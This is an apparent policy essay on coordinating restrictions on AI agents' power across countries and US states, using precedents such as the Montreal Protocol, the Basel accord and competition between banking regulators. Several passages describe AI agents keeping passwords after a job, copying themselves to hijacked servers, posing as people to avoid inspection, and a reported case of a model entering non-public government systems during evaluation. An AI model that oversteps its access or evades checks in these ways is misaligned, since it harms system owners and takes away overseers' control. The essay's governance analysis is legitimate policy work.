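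Members of the protocol also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. AI presents the same difficulty, because a customs officer can't tell whether an unrestricted agent negotiated the price of a shipment of chairs or wrote the software in a car. A country can keep unrestricted agents out of its own offices, but its companies will still compete with foreign companies that use them.

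Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to pay the additional cost of doing so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both after holding out for this help. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. Since governments offered the money and threatened the trade restrictions at nearly the same time, it is hard to know which persuaded more countries.

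A fund for AI could supply tested agent controls free of charge, along with computing power, which poorer countries want more. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November 2026 summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. They did not connect the idea to restrictions on AI's power. If donors linked the two, a country that joined late would gain computing power it could not afford alone, and would risk losing it by sheltering unrestricted agents.

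Even a treaty that every country has joined can't guarantee compliance. Members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam makers using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

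Scientists caught the cheating because they could measure the air instead of relying on factories' reports. No instrument can detect from another country that an AI agent has used a password without authorisation. The nearest substitute is probably evidence from the systems that agents break into, such as Hugging Face's servers. Countries could pool reports of these break-ins and compare them with developers' disclosures.

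### The Basel accord

Bank regulators also had to deal with a competitive penalty in the 1980s. A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. More capital makes a bank safer but usually makes its loans more expensive. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told American regulators to strengthen capital requirements and to press other countries to do the same. American and British officials worried that if they acted alone, their banks would lose business to foreign banks that held less capital, especially Japanese ones.

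In January 1987 the United States and Britain jointly proposed capital requirements for banks. Foreign bankers had reason to fear that the two countries would apply them to every bank operating in New York and London, and no large international bank could realistically leave both cities. Japan and the other leading financial countries then negotiated, and twelve countries agreed on a common standard in July 1988. By the end of 1992, their international banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. A $100 million loan to an ordinary company required $8 million of capital, while the same amount in home mortgages required $4 million.

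The 1988 Basel accord equalised the required capital ratio more successfully than the burden of meeting it. Japanese banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which helped them greatly while the Tokyo stock market was booming. John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks had gained roughly 30% over the events leading up to the accord. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accord took away the banks' advantage.

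A power restriction could go wrong in the same way if countries agreed that agents may hold only "authorised" passwords but let each government define "authorised". The countries would also have to share a test, such as the standard set of jobs after which an inspector lists what each agent still controls.

The history is encouraging for governments that don't expect universal agreement soon. If the United States and the European Union adopted the same clause and applied it to every agent used in their territory, developers elsewhere would have a strong reason to comply. But regulators would have less leverage than they had over Japanese banks, which needed offices in London, because a developer can give its model away without having an office in either territory.

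### Inspecting foreign ships

Shipowners can choose which country registers their ships, and some countries collect the fee and check very little. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tons of oil. France suffered the damage but had no say in how Liberia supervised its ships.

In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities responded by agreeing to inspect foreign ships. Each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and they shared the results. Inspectors could detain a dangerous ship until its owner repaired it. Under a principle called "no more favourable treatment", a ship from a country that had never ratified the safety conventions still had to meet them. European ports later inspected ships from badly run registries more often and banned some repeat offenders.

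Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied 4,080 inspection records from Sweden and estimated in 2008 that a ship had 63% fewer faults at its next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened without inspections, because owners also make repairs on their own. An owner could also send a ship in poor condition to a port with less strict inspections.

For AI, the equivalent of a port would be any local service an agent uses, and rules could be enforced there without a foreign government's cooperation. To buy chairs, a foreign purchasing agent has to log in to a supplier's website and pay through a bank. The supplier could demand the name of the person responsible, and the bank could reject payments that lack a valid authorisation. If an inspector found that the agent had kept access after finishing its job, the supplier could cancel its password and the bank could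 freeze its card.

This would work well only for agents that identify themselves. A tanker can't hide what kind of ship it is, but an agent can pass as an office manager by logging in with her password. An agent that copies itself to hijacked servers doesn't need a bank or a supplier's permission, so it might never reach an inspection point.

| Precedent | Pressure on outsiders | Equivalent for AI | How an unrestricted agent could escape |
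|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | No trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, and money for poorer members | Market access, chips and cloud computing only for complying developers, with free controls for late joiners | Work abroad on goods that reach the market without a trace of it |
| Basel accord | Two large financial centres set a joint standard | Two large markets adopt the same clause and test | Reach users as a free download |
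| Port inspection | Inspect and detain ships from any country | Banks, cloud companies and suppliers check agents when they connect | Pose as a person, or use only hijacked computers |

### How a large market's rule can spread

A country may not need a treaty if its market is so large that companies follow its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the EU's success in exporting its standards. In her account, the country needs a large market and officials able to enforce a strict rule. The rule's target must not be able to move elsewhere easily, and companies must find it inconvenient to make a separate version for that country.

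After the EU required phones to use a common charging socket, Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, because making two kinds of phone would have complicated production. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU, which took little more than different software.

A developer would make a similar calculation. Suppose maintaining a separate unrestricted version for foreign customers would cost $2 million a year. If selling them the restricted version would lose the developer $20 million a year in sales, it will make both versions. If the loss would be only $1 million a year, it will sell the restricted version to everyone.

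Developers can switch off spending caps and approval screens by country, so a national rule requiring them may not change the products sold abroad. A model trained to hand back passwords after a job is somewhat more likely to be sold everywhere, because the developer would have to train and test another version without that habit. The controls that are easiest to enforce from outside the model are therefore also the least likely to spread abroad on their own. A legislature could require its own developers to restrict the agents they export, but foreign customers could then buy from somebody else.

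A developer can also stay out of the strict market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. But a developer that does comply has a reason to lobby for the same rule in other countries, where it would bind competitors that never sold in the strict market.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

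The United States and China, which have the most capable developers, are talking about AI, but so far more about warnings than limits. They agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). At about the same time, the United States eased some export controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. More chips would help Chinese developers serve customers who want to avoid an American restriction, and Washington would have less to offer China in return for adopting a similar restriction.

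In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Negotiators kept chip controls out of those discussions, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

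Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By 17 November the governments had announced neither a date for the exchange due that month nor who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited there, fears that without agreed criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

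Two governments could use a power restriction to decide which AI incidents to report to each other. For example, each might promise to warn the other within a day whenever an agent from its territory gained unauthorised control of a computer in the other's territory. The warning would give the receiving government a reason to treat the intrusion as an accident, although it might be a cover story.

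An agreement that goes beyond warnings faces political opposition. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary didn't mention either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insists that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That position would rule out a world regulator for AI, but it would not obviously prevent two governments from adopting similar restrictions under their own laws.

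Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Methods for testing caps on an agent's spending would be a good candidate, since they reveal very little about how to train a better agent.

### OpenAI's proposals and the United Nations

OpenAI set out a route to international rules on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national requirements in the United States, with AI companies developing voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wants countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop.

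Compatible rules need not be identical. An American inspector could accept a French test of an agent's password controls even if French law imposed a lower spending cap. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company has helped found the Appia Foundation to make such recognition easier by turning international standards into detailed criteria for outside assessors. Recognition would save developers the cost of repeating every test in every country, but it would not remove the penalty for developers in the strictest country, because their rivals could pass the same test and still face a weaker limit.

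Lehane also wants developers to notify any organisation whose security their models bypass to access protected systems. This is needed across borders too. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia could hardly have prevented this by inspecting agents sold to Australians, since nobody had sold this one. Prevention depended on how OpenAI restricted its models in America.

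He is more reluctant to restrict open models, arguing that most of them compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. That is a fair reason to exempt them from rules about the most advanced capabilities. But if a power restriction exempted them, much of the leakage would likely occur through open models.

On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Six countries had signed the voluntary Paris Call earlier that month.

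A year is very little time for a binding treaty, and Kratsios's objection suggests that the United States would resist one. The UN could be more useful at first as a source of evidence, since its scientific panel on AI is supposed to give every country the same facts. If the panel collected reports of agents entering systems without permission, it could provide some of the evidence for a power restriction, as atmospheric scientists did for the Montreal Protocol.

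Amodei would begin with a smaller group. Under his September plan, developers in democracies would agree on common standards, while their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments wherever compliance can be verified. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that risks on the scale he describes call for governance beyond a single coalition, and proposes a UN process on verification. The Basel accord offers some support for starting with a smaller group, since twelve countries began it and more than a hundred later adopted the standard. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an unrestricted agent outside a democratic coalition could attack computers inside it, whereas an undercapitalised bank outside the Basel group mainly threatened its own depositors and creditors.

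### Verifying an agreement between states

Governments that distrust each other need ways to check compliance without handing over their secrets. Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten such methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A country can use some of them without the other country's permission, including satellite images of data centres, records of electricity use and chip shipments, and information from whistleblowers. Others require chips with special features, such as location reporting, or access for inspectors.

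Yonadav Shavit described a more detailed scheme in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It works as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory so that they know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the data and code it used for the training run.
4. Inspectors choose some chips, collect their snapshots and repeat parts of the training to see whether the record produces the same results.

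Inspectors can check a small random sample of chips because training a frontier model takes so many of them. Suppose a country owns a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 10,000.

These methods suit agreements on pacing much better than power restrictions. An agent that keeps passwords might run on eight chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 310,000 of the million chips to have the same 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Even after picking one, they would need to know what the agent was doing, because restricted and unrestricted agents can run on the same model and hardware.

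A treaty on power restrictions would need other checks. Each country could test the agents that foreign developers sell in its market, and both could give the agents they use at home the same standard jobs while the other's inspectors watched. Military agents and agents that developers use internally would be the hardest to check, since neither government would want to show the other what those agents can do. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for them. This work would be useful even if no agreement were likely soon, because negotiators can't promise restrictions that nobody knows how to check.

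### Would a national rule hand the lead to rivals?

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The argument is also a serious one against power restrictions, because a country's strongest developers use their own agents for research. If American research agents had to wait for approval and Chinese ones didn't, American developers might lose their lead. China could then have more influence over international standards and how governments use AI, and the United States would have less to bargain with.

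Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, warned the Senate that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilising vast resources to catch up. Anthropic argues, in an essay on what could happen by 2028, that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules.

The more a restriction slowed American research, the faster the American lead would shrink. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of those in another country, and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed. If the restriction slowed American progress by 10%, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and last more than six years. If it slowed progress by half, the lead would be gone in 16 months. The lead could disappear sooner if better models speed up research, since each delay would also delay the tools for the next advance.

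For most commercial agents, a mandate would probably have little effect on the lead. Restricting a purchasing agent could reduce the revenue that pays for its developer's next model, but a rule that also covered foreign agents used in the country would limit that loss.

Even for research agents, governments have more direct ways to protect a lead. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and considers the democracies' large advantage in it worth defending. A government that rejects domestic restrictions for fear of China while easing chip exports to China gives up some of that advantage. Supporters of the exports would answer that Chinese companies deprived of American chips will develop their own sooner. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't make a spending cap more dangerous to the lead.

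China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Those rules are largely about content and political control, so they aren't evidence that China would accept limits on what agents may acquire, but they do show that its government will slow its companies down when it fears losing control. An agent that takes over servers without permission should worry Chinese officials as much as anyone else.

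A lead is also less useful if the leader's own agents are out of control. Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He represents a company that sells AI and wants it used more widely, but the incidents of 2026 make his point more plausible. Talks would also help the two governments learn about each other. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

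The worry about losing the American lead over China is a much better argument against strict approval rules for research agents than against power restrictions in general. A legislature could apply the full restriction to every agent used commercially in its territory, foreign or domestic, and let research agents use a generous amount of computing power without approval. It could lower that amount if China adopted a similar limit that inspectors could verify. The ban on unauthorised copies should not wait for China, because an agent that escapes from an American laboratory is likely to do some of its first damage to American computers.

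## How competition between jurisdictions weakens rules

A government that fears losing AI developers to another country may weaken its rules before any developer leaves. American states and federal agencies have long competed for companies in this way, and the results of some older contests are now clear. This kind of race to the bottom has four steps:

1. Companies can choose which government or agency regulates them.
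2. The government or agency they choose gains jobs, taxes or fees.
3. Most of the harm from a weak rule falls on people elsewhere.
4. Other governments weaken their own rules to keep companies or win them back.

Suppose 50 states of equal size all restrict AI purchasing agents, but a developer only has to follow its home state's rule, wherever it sells. One developer would pay $10 million a year in taxes to any state that dropped the restriction. Its unrestricted agents would do $100 million of harm a year, or $2 million in each state. A state that drops the restriction to attract the developer gains $8 million a year and leaves the other 49 with $98 million of harm a year.

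The developer's old home state now suffers $2 million of harm and has lost the taxes, although its restriction is still in force. It has little to lose by dropping the restriction too. If every state drops its restriction, the developer has no reason to move, and the country still bears the harm.

### Credit cards after 1978

Before 1978, 37 states capped the interest and fees on credit cards, most at less than 18% a year, according to the think tank Demos. Minnesota capped interest at 12%. The First National Bank of Omaha offered cards to Minnesotans at up to 18%, which Nebraska allowed. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis charged its cardholders a $10 annual fee to make up for the lower interest. It complained that it was losing customers to the Omaha bank, a competitive penalty for following a cap that its rival could ignore.

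A Minnesota court ordered the Omaha bank's agent to stop seeking customers in the state, but the state's supreme court reversed the order, according to the decision on FindLaw. In December 1978 the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the bank, ruling that a banking law from the 1860s let a national bank charge customers anywhere the interest rate its home state allowed.

Citibank, whose borrowing costs were rising, asked New York's legislature to relax its cap on interest rates. The legislature refused, according to PaymentsJournal, and the bank turned to South Dakota. The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) describes what followed. South Dakota removed its interest-rate ceilings on consumer loans in February 1980. In March it let each out-of-state banking company open one bank there, provided that bank didn't try to attract local customers. Delaware passed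 a similar law in 1981, with tax rates that fell as a bank's income rose.

From 1980 to 1987, the two states gained just over half of the country's $72.4 billion growth in bank card loans, and their yearly income from bank taxes rose by $61 million. If all their new card loans bore interest, each extra percentage point of interest cost borrowers $373 million a year, and nearly all of them lived outside the two states. According to South Dakota News Watch, the governor's chief of staff ranked Citibank's arrival with the Homestead Act and Mount Rushmore among the best things that ever happened to South Dakota.

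| State | Cap on card interest | Growth in card loans, 1980–87 | Bank jobs, 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Removed in 1980 | 207,876%, from almost nothing | Up 75% |
| Delaware | Removed in 1981 | 24,375% | Up 347% |
| Illinois | Removed in 1981 | 36% | Down 1,998 |
| Indiana | Raised from 18% to 21% in 1982 | 215% | Up 1.5% |
| Iowa | Removed in 1984 | 319% | Down |
| Michigan | Kept at 1.5% a month | 110% | Down 2,035 |
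| Wisconsin | Kept at 18% | 106% | Up 1,054 |
| Whole country | | 243% | Up 7% |

Iowa removed its cap after at least one major bank said it would seriously consider moving its card business. Michigan kept its cap, and three of its large banking companies set up card or consumer-loan operations in Ohio or Delaware. But the states that followed South Dakota and Delaware gained much less. Card loans in Illinois grew more slowly than in Michigan, even though Illinois had removed its cap. Much of Iowa's growth came from a bank that had moved its national card processing to Des Moines in 1981, three years before the law changed.

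The old caps weren't necessarily good rules. Inflation exceeded 13% in 1980, so a bank that lent at 12% lost money in real terms. Higher rates also let banks offer cards to people they would otherwise have turned down. But Minnesota's residents lost the cap's protection because other states allowed higher rates, not because their legislature decided they would be better off without it.

### Lenders that chose their supervisor

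Before 2008, an American mortgage lender could change its federal supervisor by changing its charter, or operating licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervised their parent companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions, known as thrifts, which funded it through fees.

Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Countrywide said publicly that it wanted one regulator that specialised in housing, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In* includes internal documents that give a more candid account. A briefing paper noted that the OTS rarely carried out extensive on-site inspections and was generally considered less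 sophisticated than the Fed. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that the Fed was troubled by pay-option loans, which let borrowers pay so little that their debt grew, and that the OTS was not.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) promoted itself to Countrywide through an "outreach effort" that began after John Reich became the agency's director in 2005. The agency called the banks it supervised "customers" and aimed to give them wide freedom from "regulatory intrusion", according to ProPublica. It approved Countrywide's move to OTS supervision in March 2007.

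According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, paid 12–15% of the budget of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). John Reich, the OTS director, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". When the federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on risky mortgages in October 2006, the other agencies told their lenders to comply promptly, while the OTS gave thrifts more time. Washington Mutual had calculated that complying would reduce its lending by 33%. OTS examiners criticised its lending practices every year from 2004 to 2008, but the agency took no formal enforcement action until the month the bank failed. Levin adds that the OTS allowed the risky loans partly because the bank planned to sell them, which left others to bear many of the losses.

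Competition also affected stricter regulators. Former Fed governor Susan Bies told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about concerns that tighter rules for the Fed's banks would put them at a disadvantage against mortgage lenders it didn't regulate.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting companies pick their regulators had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". But it also found that regulators had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them. Countrywide switched regulators too late for the switch to explain most of its bad loans, since the subprime mortgage market froze later the same year. The possibility of switching probably did more damage than the switch, because a regulator that depends on fees from a few large companies has a reason to keep them happy.

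Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 and moved supervision of its thrifts to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. American banks can still choose between state and federal charters. Since the financial crisis, most of those that switched have been small banks moving to state charters, partly because state regulators are easier to reach, according to the Richmond Fed. A company can have good reasons to change its regulator, so a switch alone doesn't show that standards are falling.

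### When standards rise instead

The political scientist David Vogel collected cases in which trade pushed standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), he called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car emissions. Those limits applied to new cars sold in California, so a carmaker couldn't avoid them by building its cars in Ohio. Other states could adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to bring them closer to California's.

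Similarly, Germany pressed for strict European emission limits in the 1980s and largely got them. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so the limits would hurt them less than French and Italian makers of small cars. Vogel's examples usually involve a large, rich market and domestic companies that gain when its rules spread. The ICCT (2017), a clean transport research group, likewise considers how early emission standards affect carmakers when other markets later adopt similar ones.

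Labour standards have a more mixed record, perhaps because a buyer can't tell from a finished shirt how the factory treated its workers. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) covered 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. It found that countries exporting to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the link was weaker for how they treated workers in practice. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) examined 135 countries over 18 years and found that countries tended to weaken their standards when others did. This was clearer in enforcement than in written law. A government could similarly keep a power restriction in law while cutting the budget for inspecting AI agents.

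Governments may also overestimate how much business they'll lose. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, point out that companies facing identical rules suffer no competitiveness effect from them. In 2005 American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of turnover on complying with environmental rules, and about 1% in oil refining, steel, and pulp and paper. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of unequal rules and found that stricter ones could reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, particularly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with general trends in production. Stricter rules also encouraged clean inventions, though the benefits didn't appear to cover the regulated companies' costs.

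Differences in environmental rules can have larger effects within a country than between countries. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss would have been smaller. AI work can move abroad more easily than steelmaking, so AI rules may have larger international effects than the modest ones seen with environmental rules.

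### Is the competition harmful?

Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, doubts that competition between states generally makes people worse off, because a state in effect sells companies the right to operate there, and competition between sellers is usually good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises residents' wages, but attracting it means accepting lower taxes or dirtier air.

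In the model, a competing state taxes companies just enough to cover the services they use, such as police and fire protection. It tightens its pollution limit until slightly cleaner air would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them. If cleaner air would cost each resident $40 in wages but be worth $50 to them, the state should tighten the limit even if a factory leaves. When every state does this, the limits are also best for the country as a whole.

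The result holds only if residents bear the harm from their own state's pollution. It can also fail if a company or a state is powerful enough to affect the market. Revesz accepts that states may then regulate too little, but thinks they are as likely to regulate too much. He adds that if Congress sets environmental rules, states can still compete by weakening other rules or cutting taxes. Swire, one of his critics, notes the argument, especially persuasive around 1970, that national politics may protect the environment better than state politics. Revesz replies that industry can be better organised than the public in Washington too.

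He does consider pollution that crosses state lines a compelling reason for federal rules, though badly designed rules can make that pollution worse. The Clean Air Act set limits on pollution in the surrounding air, and states could help meet them by encouraging taller chimneys that sent the smoke elsewhere. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

Two conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: whose rule applies and who suffers if it is weak.

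| Case | Whose rule applies | Who suffers from a weak rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards after 1978 | The seller's home state | Mostly borrowers in other states | Several states removed or raised their caps |
| Mortgage lenders before 2008 | The supervisor the lender chose | Borrowers, investors and other banks | The OTS tolerated risky loans |
| California's car limits | The place of sale | Mostly Californians | Other states and Congress moved towards the stricter rule |
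| Pollution that stays in one state | The place of production | That state's residents | States choose the best limits in Oates and Schwab's model |

A rule on AI purchasing agents can work like California's car emissions limits if it covers every agent used in the state, whoever made it. But California can't use such a rule to regulate research agents that a Texan developer uses internally, even though one of them could break into Californian computers. A national rule is therefore most important for internal use and unauthorised copying.

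### The race with China

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the added risks.

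He doubts that a lead would last. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, when the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. These figures are old, and such votes are a poor measure of how well agents do research or break into computers. A short lead is also easier to lose through delay.

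On the second assumption, Abiri notes that China's own security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. He also cites a British programme for testing new financial products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorise them by 40%. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and later made further reforms.

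These examples show that a well-run regulator can work quickly, but an approval screen can still slow an agent down. Abiri claims that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but according to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, the regulated companies don't appear to recover their costs.

His reply to the third assumption is more persuasive for power restrictions. He argues that a country that races without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities to its adversaries and ends up releasing systems it can't control.

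There is some evidence that rivalry between the United States and China has weakened AI rules in both countries. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI order because he thought its requirements threatened American leadership. China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and Abiri reports that scholars see competition as part of the reason. But China kept its other controls, and outsiders can only infer its officials' motives.

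### One federal rule, or a weak one

American companies have also cited the race with China when opposing state AI laws. In 2025, Google asked the federal government for a law that would override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI's submission proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and warned against a patchwork of rules. That May, the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. In December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

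The case for one federal rule is strong. The damage from an agent that hijacks computers crosses state lines, so even Revesz's argument supports federal action. A federal rule would also stop states from using weaker restrictions to attract developers. Developers could build one set of controls for the whole country, and federal inspectors could check research agents wherever the developer kept them.

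Congress can take away states' powers without replacing their rules. Federal banking law overrode Minnesota's cap on credit card interest, and Congress never set a general cap of its own. In 1996, Congress stopped states from overseeing certain privately sold securities, which later included many of the complex mortgage investments that failed in the financial crisis. Denise Voigt Crawford, a Texas securities regulator, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this had prevented states from acting in areas that contributed to the crisis.

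In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) exempted national banks from state laws against predatory mortgages. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019) that the exempted banks then added more penalties for early repayment to their loans. In counties where those banks had a large market share, lenders that the exemption didn't cover also began to offer riskier loans. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argues in *Neglect and Inaction* that the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision were reluctant to act against banks that could switch regulators and take their fees with them.

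Congress could reduce this danger by letting state power restrictions stand until a federal restriction on the same conduct is in force. A state's requirement for expiring passwords, for example, would lapse on the day developers had to meet a federal one. Developers that dislike following several state rules would then have a reason to want the federal rule finished quickly.

### Delays in Europe

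The EU already has a common AI law, so companies there have pressed for more time. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the AI Act. A European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties.

The Commission reasonably explained that the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready. The proposal also left the main duties of general-purpose model developers in force. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 would have paid for controls that their rivals could put off, much as Honda did when Congress delayed the American car limits. Abiri notes that Britain also delayed a broad AI bill, partly because ministers worried about scaring off investment.

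### Warning signs

Threats to relocate are easy to check against what happens next. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover developers doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A threat to relocate is most suspicious when moving wouldn't free the company from the rule and legislators grant an exemption anyway.

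The important figures for delays are the total number of months and the number of times the government has given the same reason. One postponement to a fixed date may just allow time to finish a test for password controls. A second one because the test still isn't ready suggests that nobody is under much pressure to finish it. It also matters whether a weaker rule applies in the meantime, as one did for American cars in 1975.

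A reader can judge a federal law that bars stricter state rules by comparing what states may require of AI agents before it takes effect with what federal law will require afterwards. If states could require spending caps but federal law will not, the new law weakens the restriction, even though it treats every developer equally.

The last warning sign is a regulator that depends on fees from companies that can leave. Its accounts should show how much the largest company pays. Fees alone are a poor warning sign, since drug companies help fund the FDA but can't choose another regulator for the American market, whereas Washington Mutual could have left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by changing its charter. If five frontier developers funded an AI regulator equally, each would supply 20% of its budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. The law should therefore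 fix the fees, prevent developers from choosing another supervisor, and guarantee the regulator's budget if a developer stops paying.
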